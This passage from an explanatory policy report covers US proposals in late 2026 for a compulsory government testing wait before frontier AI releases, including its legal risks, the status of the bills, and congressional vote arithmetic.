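They could also argue that the government is delaying a sale. Merger review also delays deals between newspaper companies, and the Supreme Court ruled in a 1945 case against the Associated Press that antitrust law applies to the press. Selling access to a hosted model looks much like an ordinary business deal, though putting weights online for anyone to study looks more like publishing.

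A wait for hosted models would therefore probably survive a lawsuit if the law had clear standards and gave quick access to the courts. A wait for published weights is at more risk, though the government could still win if judges focused on what the weights do. The worst result for safety would be a ruling that struck down the wait only for published weights, because nobody can undo those releases. Drafters could reduce that risk by requiring the NSA to ask a judge for an order before the 30 days run out, but the agency would then have less time to test because it would spend part of the month preparing a case.

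### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses, and a member would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

- **American AI Security Act:** The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. Gottheimer was still making the case for compulsory reviews on 17 November.
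- **FRONTIER Act:** It went to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9925 (119th)* (2026), and by mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported. By 1 December Trahan was instead rewriting the bill and might proceed without him.
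- **Senate draft:** The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. Cruz had said that his committee might consider a bill, but he and Thune will lose their leadership posts when Democrats take control of the Senate in January.
- **Anthropic's draft:** In early November it was still a private document that the company had shared with members of Congress.
- **Third Way's vetting:** It remained a think tank's recommendation without a bill of its own.

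*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act, which would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also require more reports of safety incidents, and disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The roundup does not list a fixed waiting period among the changes.

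Some members of Congress want to go further. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists, with no deadline for ending the pause. Senator Mark Warner proposes a testing process led by NIST. Bill text from his office would have the Commerce Department set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within 90 days (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Representative Ted Lieu plans to keep pushing the AI Kill Switch Act, which Politico first reported in July.

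Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but a bill usually needs 60 votes to get through the Senate. President Trump, whose June order disclaimed any compulsory preclearance, could also veto it. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so a compulsory wait would need his signature or the support of about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.
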